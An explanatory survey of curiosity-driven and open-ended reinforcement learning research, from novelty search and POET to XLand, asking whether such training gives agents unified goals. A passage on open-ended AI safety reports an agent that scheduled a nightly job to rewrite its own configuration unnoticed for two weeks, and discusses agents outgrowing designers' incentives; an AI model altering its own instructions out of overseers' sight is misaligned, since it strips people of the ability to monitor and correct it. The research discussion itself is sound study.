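Tetris is a counterexample to the idea that curiosity generally leads to survival. In *SMiRL* (2019), agents trained on two kinds of curiosity reward, including random network distillation, built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores got worse. Clearing rows keeps a game of Tetris going, but it also makes the board emptier and more familiar. The paper's own method instead rewards agents for keeping their surroundings predictable. In some environments, the paper added a curiosity bonus to this method because exploring helped the agent find better ways to avoid surprise.

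Survival in these games thus resembles that of Ring and Orseau's ideal knowledge seeker, which protects itself in order to keep learning, but it does not meet the definition of a unifying goal. A harder test would be a world in which the agent has to work to stay alive. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, proposes an environment where limited resources make otherwise stable habits unsustainable, to test whether this pressure corrects the usual failures of intrinsic rewards.

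### Whether game designers supplied the direction

Pathak's and Burda's teams both suggest that the Mario agent progressed through 11 levels because of how people designed them, which is a simpler explanation than the pursuit of a distant goal. Designers lead players onward by showing them new things and teaching skills in order of difficulty. In Mario, unfamiliar scenery and the end of the level lie in the same direction, so an agent rewarded only for seeing something new will appear to be trying to finish.

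If this is right, curiosity should match the score in some games and not in others, depending on how each game is built. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) report data that fit this in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. In Breakout, two agents trained only on curiosity earned about 0.070 and 0.079 points per step over their training, more than the 0.058 earned by an agent trained on the score alone. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the curious agents earned 0.18 and 0.14, close to the 0.15 earned by random play and well below the 0.76 earned by the agent trained on the score.

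The study's main purpose was to compare intrinsic measures with task reward and with human play. The researchers recorded more than two billion steps from seven kinds of agent, including one that acted at random and one that did nothing, in Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a wood-chopping task in Minecraft. For each of 26 agent-game pairings, they calculated the variety of images the agent saw (input entropy), how much its experience revealed about the game's rules, and how much its actions influenced what happened next. They also measured human similarity, which is the share of distinct images common to the agent's record and human players' records.

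| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Agents that saw more varied things therefore resembled human players more closely than agents that scored well did. In Montezuma's Revenge, the intrinsic measures barely correlated with the score (0.00 to 0.19). However, the figures for single games come from too few agents to be statistically significant.

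These results don't show that people play out of curiosity. Matusch and colleagues shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so the comparison covers roughly where agents and people went, not why. The human datasets were small, and the players' instructions were unknown. The agent that did nothing scored lowest on every measure in all four games, which probably raised all the correlations. If designers build levels that draw people and curious agents to the same places, the two sets of records will overlap even if the people are trying to win.

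Curiosity seems able to produce skill without a designer's help, although most of the apparent long-term direction came from the games. One of the robots in the study of 54 environments, a simulated ant with eight joints, developed something like a walk with no game level to guide it. Another robot learned to hit two balls with a paddle. But the ant was free to walk in any direction, and nothing in the results suggests that it was trying to reach a particular place.

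### Curiosity-only training in 2025 and 2026

These experiments relied on surprise and novelty largely because learning progress took too much computation to measure with large networks. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) look for a way to measure it with less computation. They use a sequence model trained in advance on many possible worlds. Given a series of observations from a new world, the model can infer its rules and predict what comes next without any change to the model's weights. A separate policy chooses what to observe. The policy's reward for an observation is how much better the model predicts everything that follows when that observation is included in its input than when it is masked.

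They prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can equal information gain in every environment, because neighbouring moments resemble each other. Observing the mouse on square 5 helps the model predict that the mouse will be on square 6 next, even if the model has learned nothing about the maze. This problem disappears when every trial is separate, as when a scientist chooses an experiment and reads off the result, and the new reward then approaches information gain as the series of trials gets longer.

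The experiments used three tasks of this kind: estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, the code-breaking game Mastermind, and a game about how potions transform stones. Policies trained on prediction error did well at Mastermind without noise. In the noisy versions of all three tasks, they did worse than choosing at random, while policies trained on the new reward still did well.

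So agents can avoid the noisy-television trap, at least where their actions do not alter the world, as in Zhu and Van Roy's bandits. Elmoznino and colleagues list the obstacles to using the method over a single long lifetime: the model's input has a fixed maximum length, each further observation improves its predictions less, and the reward is available only after a run ends. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which also proposes rewarding learning progress, still describes reliable exploration near noisy televisions as an open problem.

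Researchers have also begun to apply the word "curiosity" to language models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, argues that current language-model agents only vary what they sample. In its account, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions during the task, choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions, and retain what it learns after the observations have left its input. For open-ended curiosity, the agent must also choose what to investigate. The game-playing agents of 2018 arguably come closer to the first four conditions than most language-model agents do, because their world models kept learning from the agents' actions.

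*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten Game Boy games, including two from the Pokémon series, and reports that curiosity alone cannot clear games this complex. It instead uses curiosity to gather information for another agent. Curious agents learn to find unusual events, and a model that can read images turns their best runs into written guides. The guides raised the other agent's average success on short tasks only from 40.7% to 41.5%. They raised success from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket but lowered it in several other games.

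One design choice in Ashok and colleagues' experiments made agents look as if they had a lasting goal. The agent earned a reward for any screen unlike those in its record of earlier screens, and the experimenters wiped the record at the start of every episode to keep the reward stable. The agents often learned a single route to one highly rewarded event, such as entering a new map, and followed it again after each reset. The event counted as new each time because the record of the last visit had been erased. The experimenters had to start later agents with a record of the earlier discoveries to get them to look for anything else.

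## Novelty search and POET as searches for diversity in a population

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search breeds a population of agents using a record of past behaviour, like the one the Game Boy agents needed. It favours agents that behave unlike any before them, so variety builds up across the population even if each agent does only one thing.

### How novelty search works

An evolutionary algorithm usually gives each agent in a population a fitness score, such as how close it came to a goal, and makes the next generation from altered copies of the best scorers. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that replaces the fitness score with a novelty score.

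The experimenters first choose a short description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot stops. After each trial, the algorithm compares the new behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel when they appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

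where x is the new behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are the recorded behaviours closest to it. Suppose k is 3 and a mouse stops in a corner of a maze. If the nearest stopping places on record are 2, 3 and 7 squares away, the mouse scores 4. The agents with the highest scores become parents, and any agent that scores above a threshold joins the archive. Once the record contains three mice that stopped in that corner, the next one to stop there scores zero.

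Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends that led close to the exit. One version of the algorithm rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, a second rewarded them for finishing somewhere new, and a third picked parents at random. They also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could.

| Task | Novelty search | Search for the objective | Random selection |
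|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Harder maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |
| Walking, average distance over 50 runs | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tested |

Novelty search and the search that rewarded closeness to the exit both always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. In the harder maze, a robot has to move well away from the exit before it can reach it, so rewarding closeness worked no better than chance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the best from the search that rewarded distance.

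The third row shows how much novelty search depended on the maze's outer walls. When robots could leave the maze, they could always stop at a new spot in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. The difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 is too small to be statistically significant.

Novelty search's success also depends on how behavior is described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

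The training system computes the novelty score, and a robot has no access to the archive during its trial, so none of these robots was looking for novelty. Lehman and Stanley report that the successful robots typically went straight through the maze, whichever kind of search had produced them. Novelty search therefore produced robots that behaved as if they had a destination, although the search itself had none. Each robot had a sensor that pointed towards the exit, so its network may have learned either to steer by the sensor or to follow a fixed route. Moving the exit would distinguish between these explanations.

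### The stepping-stone argument

A stepping stone is an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it. Lehman and Stanley's example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens if you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

Lehman and Stanley argue that an objective often fails to reward stepping stones, the intermediate behaviours that lead to it. If an algorithm rewards a two-legged robot for distance, it favours robots that fall as far forward as possible, which is probably not a step towards walking. Novelty search instead rewards every new way of falling. Once the population has tried the simple ways, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

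One objection to novelty search is that it might wander forever, because there are endless ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley reply that physics and walls limit what a robot can do, and that their method tends to find simple behaviours first because it starts with small networks and adds connections gradually. They also tried recording each robot's position 200 times per trial, which vastly increased the number of possible behaviours, and novelty search still solved the harder maze about as quickly. But the maze without outer walls shows that their reply doesn't hold in every world.

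A second objection is that the designers give the search a good deal of guidance when they choose the description. Novelty search ignores the objective while it runs, but the designers knew the objective when they chose what would count as different. In the maze task, they described each robot's behavior by its final position, which is what matters for getting out.

Lehman and Stanley don't claim that novelty search is better in general. They note that it doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one, and suggest using an objective for that stage.

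Quality-diversity methods search for both diversity and performance. They divide possible behaviours into niches and keep the best agent found in each, such as the fastest robot for each style of walking. They also test the offspring of one niche in the others. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in which an algorithm evolved images until a neural network recognised them as particular kinds of object. The ancestors of a good image in one category had often belonged to seemingly unrelated categories. Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of game states, is closely related to these methods.

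### How POET invents obstacle courses

Novelty search and quality diversity look for many solutions in a fixed world, so they can run out of new ones to find. POET also generates new problems. In the original experiments, the problems were two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and the agents were two-legged walkers.

POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

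1. It makes altered copies of courses on which the paired walker already scores at least 200, for example by widening the gaps.
2. It tests a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50, which means it is too hard, or above 300, which means it is too easy. Among the rest, it gives priority to courses unlike any it has had before. When there are more than 20 active courses, it retires the oldest.
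3. It trains one walker on each course. At each training step, it tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards those that scored well.
4. From time to time, it tests the walkers on one another's courses. If a visiting walker does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, POET replaces the resident with a copy of the visitor.

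In one run, these transfers produced a better walker for flat ground. The original walker there had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where the copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump after several hundred rounds of training. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course. With further training it scored 349 there, while the croucher reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

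### What the comparisons with POET establish

Wang and colleagues first tried to train new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rugged ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, where 230 counts as solving a course. Because walkers lose 100 points for falling, these had learned to stand still in front of the first serious obstacle.

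A hand-built curriculum did better, starting on flat ground and raising the difficulty step by step towards a chosen course. It used as much computation as POET had spent on that course. It often solved the least difficult group of courses but fell well short on the two harder groups. POET without transfers solved none of the courses in the hardest group. With transfers, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts per run to replace a walker succeeded.

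These are strong results, but the researchers chose the test courses from those POET had already solved, which favours POET. The results show that POET can solve some courses that simpler methods can't, but not that it would solve a course picked in advance. Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee this.

In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) evolved the walkers' bodies as well as their networks. POET kept a greater variety of bodies in its populations than either of two hand-built sequences of courses did. But walkers from one of those sequences, which switched between five courses every five generations, coped well with many new courses, while POET's walkers coped mainly with courses somewhat like those they had already met. A system can therefore produce a diverse population of agents that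 can handle only a fairly narrow range of courses.

### A measure of continuing innovation

The original POET eventually ran out of new courses because it had only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed obstacles with small neural networks that can generate ground of almost any shape.

This required a new way to tell whether a course was novel. Enhanced POET ranks all its past and present walkers by their scores on a course, and treats the course as novel if the ranking is unusual. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. The method needs no information about stumps or gaps, so designers could apply it to quite different worlds.

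Wang and colleagues measure progress by counting the novel environments that the system has both created and solved, a total they call ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far in the run, and if some walker later solves it. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. Wang and colleagues expect that it would eventually stop rising in such a simple world.

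A rising count means the system keeps finding new problems it can solve. The count could rise forever even if every walker had the same goal.

### Where the goals are in POET

Every walker in the original POET earned the same reward at each step:

reward = 130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × motor effort

or −100 for a fall. The courses changed, but the reward formula never did. Walkers jumped, climbed down steps or braced for a landing because those movements carried them forward over different ground.

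The range of gaits is therefore no evidence that any one walker has a range of aims. A walker has one course at a time and never chooses between courses, so it can't take up or drop an activity. The range of gaits isn't evidence against unified aims either, because walkers that all aimed only to move forward would also produce it. As CoinRun showed, we can't infer an agent's learned aim from its reward alone. Every course runs from left to right, so going right, reaching the end and getting past obstacles all earn a walker the same reward.

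The closest thing in POET to an individual with a history is a line of copies, such as the crouching walker that learned to stand. The skills it learned on the stumps later improved its walking on flat ground. But neither the walker's behavior nor POET's transfer to the stumps was aimed at learning to stand. POET detected the benefit by testing the walker on the flat course afterwards. One activity therefore helped another without means-end dependence.

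Much the same is true of a popular historical argument for stepping stones. Wang and colleagues point out that microwave ovens came from people studying radar, not from people trying to heat food faster. Such examples give a society good reason to support many lines of research, although they leave out all the research that led nowhere. But the radar engineers did have an objective, and a community can explore many directions even while each of its members pursues a single goal for decades.

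### Language models as judges of what is interesting

POET measures whether a task is new and learnable, but not whether it is worth learning, so an agent could spend years on slightly different versions of the same chore. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this by using a large pretrained model, which has learned human opinions from its training data, to judge which tasks are interesting. Agents trained on the tasks it chose did better than agents trained on tasks chosen at random or by learning progress alone. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the approach to environments written in code, so the system isn't limited to a fixed list of tasks.

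If such a system kept returning to, say, building and repairing things, the lasting interest would more likely belong to the model that chooses the tasks, which learned it from people. The agent being trained might have no preference, even though it would appear to have developed one.

### Whether a benchmark score unifies the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of programs that rewrite their own code. It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent analyzes records of its own performance on a coding benchmark, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

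Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring are more likely to be chosen as parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original agent. Agents improved less when there was no archive or when the original agent made all the changes.

The benchmark score acts as a unifying aim for the system as a whole. It persists because the designers fixed the rule for choosing parents and the agents cannot rewrite it. It also explains most of what the agents built, including more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best. The score has less control over which agents the system keeps, since the archive accepts working agents with poor scores. Keeping these agents can still lead to higher scores. Twice in the ancestry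 of the best agent, a new version did worse than its parent, but its descendants later beat all their predecessors.

The researchers designed this unification, so we can learn little from it about whether exploratory agents develop unifying goals by themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could also evolve its tasks, which would free it from a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes".

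The individual agents are harder to assess. The language model inside them never changes, so anything the system learns must be in the surrounding code. That code also helped on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot's problems, compared with 14.2% for the original agent and 30.7% for the best agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Selecting agents by their SWE-bench scores seems to have produced general tools rather than an attachment to SWE-bench. A stronger test of whether the tools depend on the goal they serve would be to change the benchmark halfway through a run and see which tools later agents remove.

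Researchers have since changed how such systems choose parents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants, so a mediocre agent can be a good choice if its lineage is promising. This resembles the far-sighted robot that cleared rubble to reach the gadgets, except that the foresight is in the selection rule and not in an agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues this work with what it calls "comparative evolution" of coding agents. Live-SWE-agent, which the survey also covers, improves its own tools while working on a problem, so the changes take place within one agent's lifetime.

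### Whether open-ended search makes goals unpredictable

If a system keeps producing new agents, its designers may be unable to say what those agents will aim for. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains this difficulty by distinguishing between what the designers hope to get, the incentives they build into the search, and the resulting agents' incentives.

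In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward the result they want, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, the choice of reward is more like a guess about the conditions in which something good might emerge. Soares's example of evolution and birth control suggests that agents produced under a single standard of success need not end up with a single goal, or with the goal of meeting that standard.

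Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap may have benefits as well as dangers. The classic fear in AI safety is an agent that is too unified, such as one that turns the whole planet into paperclips because its designers asked for paperclips. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that most of what we value, including art and justice, depends on humans having questioned the drives that evolution gave them. They suggest that we might even want agents to outgrow the incentives of the search that produced them.

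Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, give a more formal argument. They define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable to an observer. Suppose the observer stops learning at time t. Novelty means that for any later time t′ there is a still later time t* at which

expected error about the product at t* > expected error about the product at t′

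Learnability means that an observer who watches for longer makes better predictions. So an inspector who approves a system today and then stops watching will eventually face products that are harder to predict than any the inspector considered. Some of them might be harmful or have different goals.

The argument's weak step is inferring unpredictable goals from unpredictable products. Enhanced POET produces courses and gaits that nobody could foresee, but its designers know it will reward every walker for moving forward. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment. Their argument is stronger for systems that can alter the source of their own aims. They cite a report of an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for language-model agents, that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in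 its behaviour for two weeks. Open-ended search didn't produce that agent, but the case shows how aims stored in memory can drift.

Sheth and colleagues also answer three more general objections:

- Groups of agents may learn to cooperate without being told to. They reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer or less restricted one.
- Open-ended search can make AI safer by finding unusual ways in which a model fails. They agree, but point out that the same search can produce failures that nobody has tested for.
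- Safety rules may be impossible to enforce, or may stifle useful discoveries. They reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad limits on research.

The learnability condition suggests another reply, which is to keep watching the system. An observer who does this makes better predictions than one who approved the system once and left, and Sheth and colleagues recommend oversight that adapts as the system changes. This may not be enough if the system changes faster than people can study it.

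Experience with living things gives no clear answer about whether people can control an open-ended process. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of such a process afterwards. But the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest left the pest unharmed and did great damage to other wildlife.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a more direct experiment in which researchers run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random events. The researchers could then put agents from each copy in the same unfamiliar world. If the agents sought similar things there, their goals would be more predictable than the courses or tools the search had produced.

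## Automatic curricula and XLand as broad training on given goals

POET varies the terrain its walkers cross but rewards every walker for moving forward. In some larger systems, an algorithm also chooses the agent's goal, which may change every episode. It isn't obvious what, if anything, an agent trained this way would come to care about.

An automatic curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that an algorithm chooses to suit what the agent can currently learn. The algorithm may follow the agent's progress, design levels to defeat it, or supply opponents that improve along with it.

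### Teachers that follow progress

Suppose a mouse can train in three mazes. In the small one, it found the cheese in 98 of its last 100 attempts, the same as in the 100 before. In the medium one, its successes rose from 30 to 45 per 100 attempts. In the huge one, it has never succeeded. A teacher program that picks the task with the fastest progress will choose the medium maze until the mouse's improvement there slows. By then the mouse may be good enough to sometimes find the cheese in the huge maze.

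*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) lists several methods that choose tasks by learning progress. Other curricula use simpler rules. For example, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube by starting with a narrow range of simulated conditions and widening the range whenever the hand did well at the edge of it.

Oudeyer's robots also followed learning progress, but they earned reward for that progress and chose their own activities. Here the teacher follows the mouse's progress and chooses the next maze, and the mouse earns reward for getting the cheese.

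### PAIRED and solvable levels

A program can also try to build levels that the agent fails. The obvious way is to reward this adversary whenever the agent scores badly, but then the adversary can simply wall off the cheese. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this by adding a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains a "protagonist", which is the agent they want to improve, and an "antagonist", which is on the adversary's side. Both play each level, and the adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

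regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1, minus 0.01 for each step taken, and the protagonist can't yet find its way around walls.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour around a wall | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long labyrinth | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

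The adversary gets the most reward from a short detour around a wall, because that is the easiest maze the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. Once the protagonist learns to walk around the wall, the adversary gets no reward for the maze and has to build a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues tested this in grid mazes where the adversary placed the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point. The mazes the protagonist could solve kept getting longer under PAIRED, but not when the adversary only tried to lower the agent's score or when the program placed the walls at random. They then tested the agents on human-designed mazes. PAIRED's agents solved one labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against the score-lowering adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random walls solved neither.

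Dennis and colleagues also prove that if the three players reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly do as well as they can, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Training may never reach such an equilibrium, but the result suggests that a regret-seeking adversary would tend to correct a mistaken goal. Suppose the protagonist has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is. A maze with the cheese elsewhere then produces high regret, so the adversary should keep building such mazes until the protagonist goes to the cheese instead. It should therefore be hard for an agent to keep an aim of its own under this kind of training, at least if the adversary can build levels in which pursuing that aim reduces its reward.

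Later methods extend the idea to games with opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of levels that have produced high regret. It trains the learner on high-regret pairs of level and opponent, because the level and the opponent that are each hardest on average may not form the hardest pair. In laser tag, the levels MAESTRO chose contained more walls as training went on.

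### Hide-and-seek

Opponents can provide a curriculum without anyone designing levels, because each side's new trick gives the other a new problem. The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each episode. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite, and neither side earned anything for touching an object.

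| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes of training, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| Forts | Hiders wall themselves in with locked boxes | 25 million |
| Ramps | Seekers use ramps to jump over the walls | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
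| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing works because an agent standing on a box it has grabbed can still push itself along, and the box moves with it.

The reward was the same throughout, so the six stages are different means to one aim. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away only after the seekers started using them. This is good evidence that training kept the behaviour because it helped the hiders stay hidden. It's weaker evidence about the trained policy, which might keep locking ramps out of habit even against seekers that couldn't climb. An experimenter could test this by disabling the ramps and continuing the training.

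Hide-and-seek can be compared with curiosity because Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of agent with the same boxes and ramps. They trained some curious agents on a visit-count bonus and others on random network distillation, and measured how far the agents and boxes moved. When the visit count covered only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent moved around and shifted boxes consistently. When it also covered the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, the boxes moved much less. Random network distillation did slightly better than visit counts with the full observations. A curious agent therefore moved boxes consistently when the designers had in effect told it that box positions mattered, whereas in hide-and-seek the agents had a reason to move boxes because they faced opponents.

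Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills carried over to other tasks. They replaced the last layer of each network and trained the agents on five new tasks, comparing them with agents trained first on visit counts and with agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the visit-count agents at counting boxes that had gone out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, although they had been building shelters for themselves for hundreds of millions of episodes.

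Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with one another to reuse. If so, building shelters had become part of a routine for hiding. These agents don't seem inclined to build shelters for its own sake, though replacing the last layer could also have disrupted a preference for it.

### How XLand generates worlds and goals

Hide-and-seek has one goal for each side, while XLand, a simulated 3D environment built at DeepMind, has more than 10¹⁸ possible goals. Each XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player and a set of other players.

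A program builds the worlds from tiles such as floors and ramps, adding one tile at a time and following rules about which tiles fit together. A 9-by-9-tile world has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. To get harder worlds, Stooke and colleagues trained an agent to find a single object, altered the worlds at random, and kept an altered world if the agent reached the object in at least 1 but fewer than 50 of 100 attempts.

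The goals are built from about 200 simple conditions, such as "the black cube is near the purple cube", "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the opponent can see me", along with their negations. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a set of conditions that must all be true at once. With each condition counting as 1 if it's true and 0 if it's false, the reward at each step is

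r = max over options of (min over the conditions in that option)

Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere while standing on the blue floor, or see the opponent". An agent that holds the sphere on the orange floor meets only one of the first option's two conditions, so that option yields 0. If the opponent then walks into view, the second option yields 1, and so does the whole goal. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns 1 for every step on which its goal is met. It can see its own goal but not the other players' goals. It can't see its reward either, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

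Two players' randomly chosen goals are almost never fully opposed, so the program edits them step by step until the game is about as competitive as the designers want.

### Three filters and five generations

Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Before training on a task, the system runs the agent and a player that acts at random on it for ten episodes each. It accepts the task only if:

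- the agent rarely gets a high score already;
- the agent almost always beats the random player by some margin;
- the random player does badly.

Stooke and colleagues describe one possible setting that rejects any task on which the agent scored above 450 in any of the ten episodes. The thresholds change during training because several agents train in parallel, and from time to time a copy of a better agent, with slightly altered thresholds, replaces a worse one. In later generations, the accepted tasks became more competitive, with stronger opponents and fewer options per goal, though nobody had programmed that trend. Removing only the filters cut the agents' scores on their weaker games by about 65%.

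At the beginning, the agents had trouble getting any reward at all. An agent that has met its goal risks losing reward by touching anything, so ordinary training discourages it from interacting with the world. Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by a method called self reward-play, which replaces the usual reward with

r_srp = |r now − r one step ago|

If the goal is to hold the purple sphere, the agent earns a reward of 1 for picking it up, another 1 for putting it down, and so on. Agents trained with this method and the filters earned reward in 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps. Agents trained without either learned nothing useful.

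The agent saw the same goal throughout each episode. Self reward-play therefore rewarded the agent for leaving the goal state as well as for reaching it, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding attachment to an outcome.

The first two of the five generations used self reward-play, and the other three used the true reward. For its first 4 billion steps, each new generation also learned to imitate the best agent of the previous one, but only while the new agent's goal was unmet. Later agents therefore never copied the habit of undoing a success.

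To compare scores across such different games, Stooke and colleagues divided each score by the score of the best mixture of reference agents on the same goal. A result above 100% means the agent outscored that mixture.

| Result on test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score at the median | 79% | 112% |

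The final agent reached at least 82% of the reference score in nine out of ten games. The 5% of tasks in which it never scored were impossible for people too. Most of them required the agent to make an unwilling opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and a physics bug broke one. None of the test worlds or games had appeared in training.

### What the agent does with a goal

In one recorded episode, the agent could meet its goal in any of three ways, two of which were putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. The agent could see the pyramid and the floor, so it picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the floor. About 2.5 seconds into the episode, it saw a yellow sphere. The network's estimate of the value of the sphere option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere.

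The designers built some of this in. The network separately estimates the reward it would get from pursuing each option, and a component called the goal-attention module shifts to an option whose estimate is higher than the estimate for the whole goal. But the agent still had to learn the estimates and the skills.

A second episode shows the agent experimenting. It had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent pushed all three together, then alternated between looking at them and rearranging them for most of a minute. When it reached a correct arrangement, it looked once more and then left the cubes alone.

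The agent rearranged the cubes to reach its given goal and stopped when the goal was met. An agent trained on novelty would have had no reason to stop there, because there were many arrangements it hadn't seen. The XLand agent could tell when it had met the goal. Stooke and colleagues used a map of its network's internal activity to distinguish rewarded moments from unrewarded ones with at least 80% accuracy, even though the agent never sees its reward.

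The same thing happened when the agent had to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. The final agent often trapped the sphere against a wall with its body and then stayed still for the rest of the episode.

Within an episode, the agent's behaviour is organised around the given goal, which explains what the agent picks up, when it changes its plan and when it stops. The researchers selected these few episodes and offer their interpretations partly as hypotheses. Even so, the episodes come closer to showing means-end dependence than the key-collecting in Montezuma's Revenge, because here the agent dropped an activity when it was no longer needed.

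### Changing the goal halfway through

If the agent became attached to the goal it was pursuing, a change of goal should disrupt it. Stooke and colleagues tested this on 500 simple tasks, giving the agent one goal for 450 steps and then a different one for 900 steps. They compared its score on the second goal with the score it got when they wiped its memory at the change, as if a new episode were starting. The two scores were almost identical, even though the goal had never changed within an episode during training.

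This result is evidence against any attachment strong enough to compete with the current goal, but the network's design made the result likely. The part that remembers earlier observations comes before the part that receives the goal, so the memory never receives the goal directly. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this is why the agent adapts so easily. An agent whose memory did receive the goal directly might be slower to abandon it, and we would learn more from running the test on such an agent.

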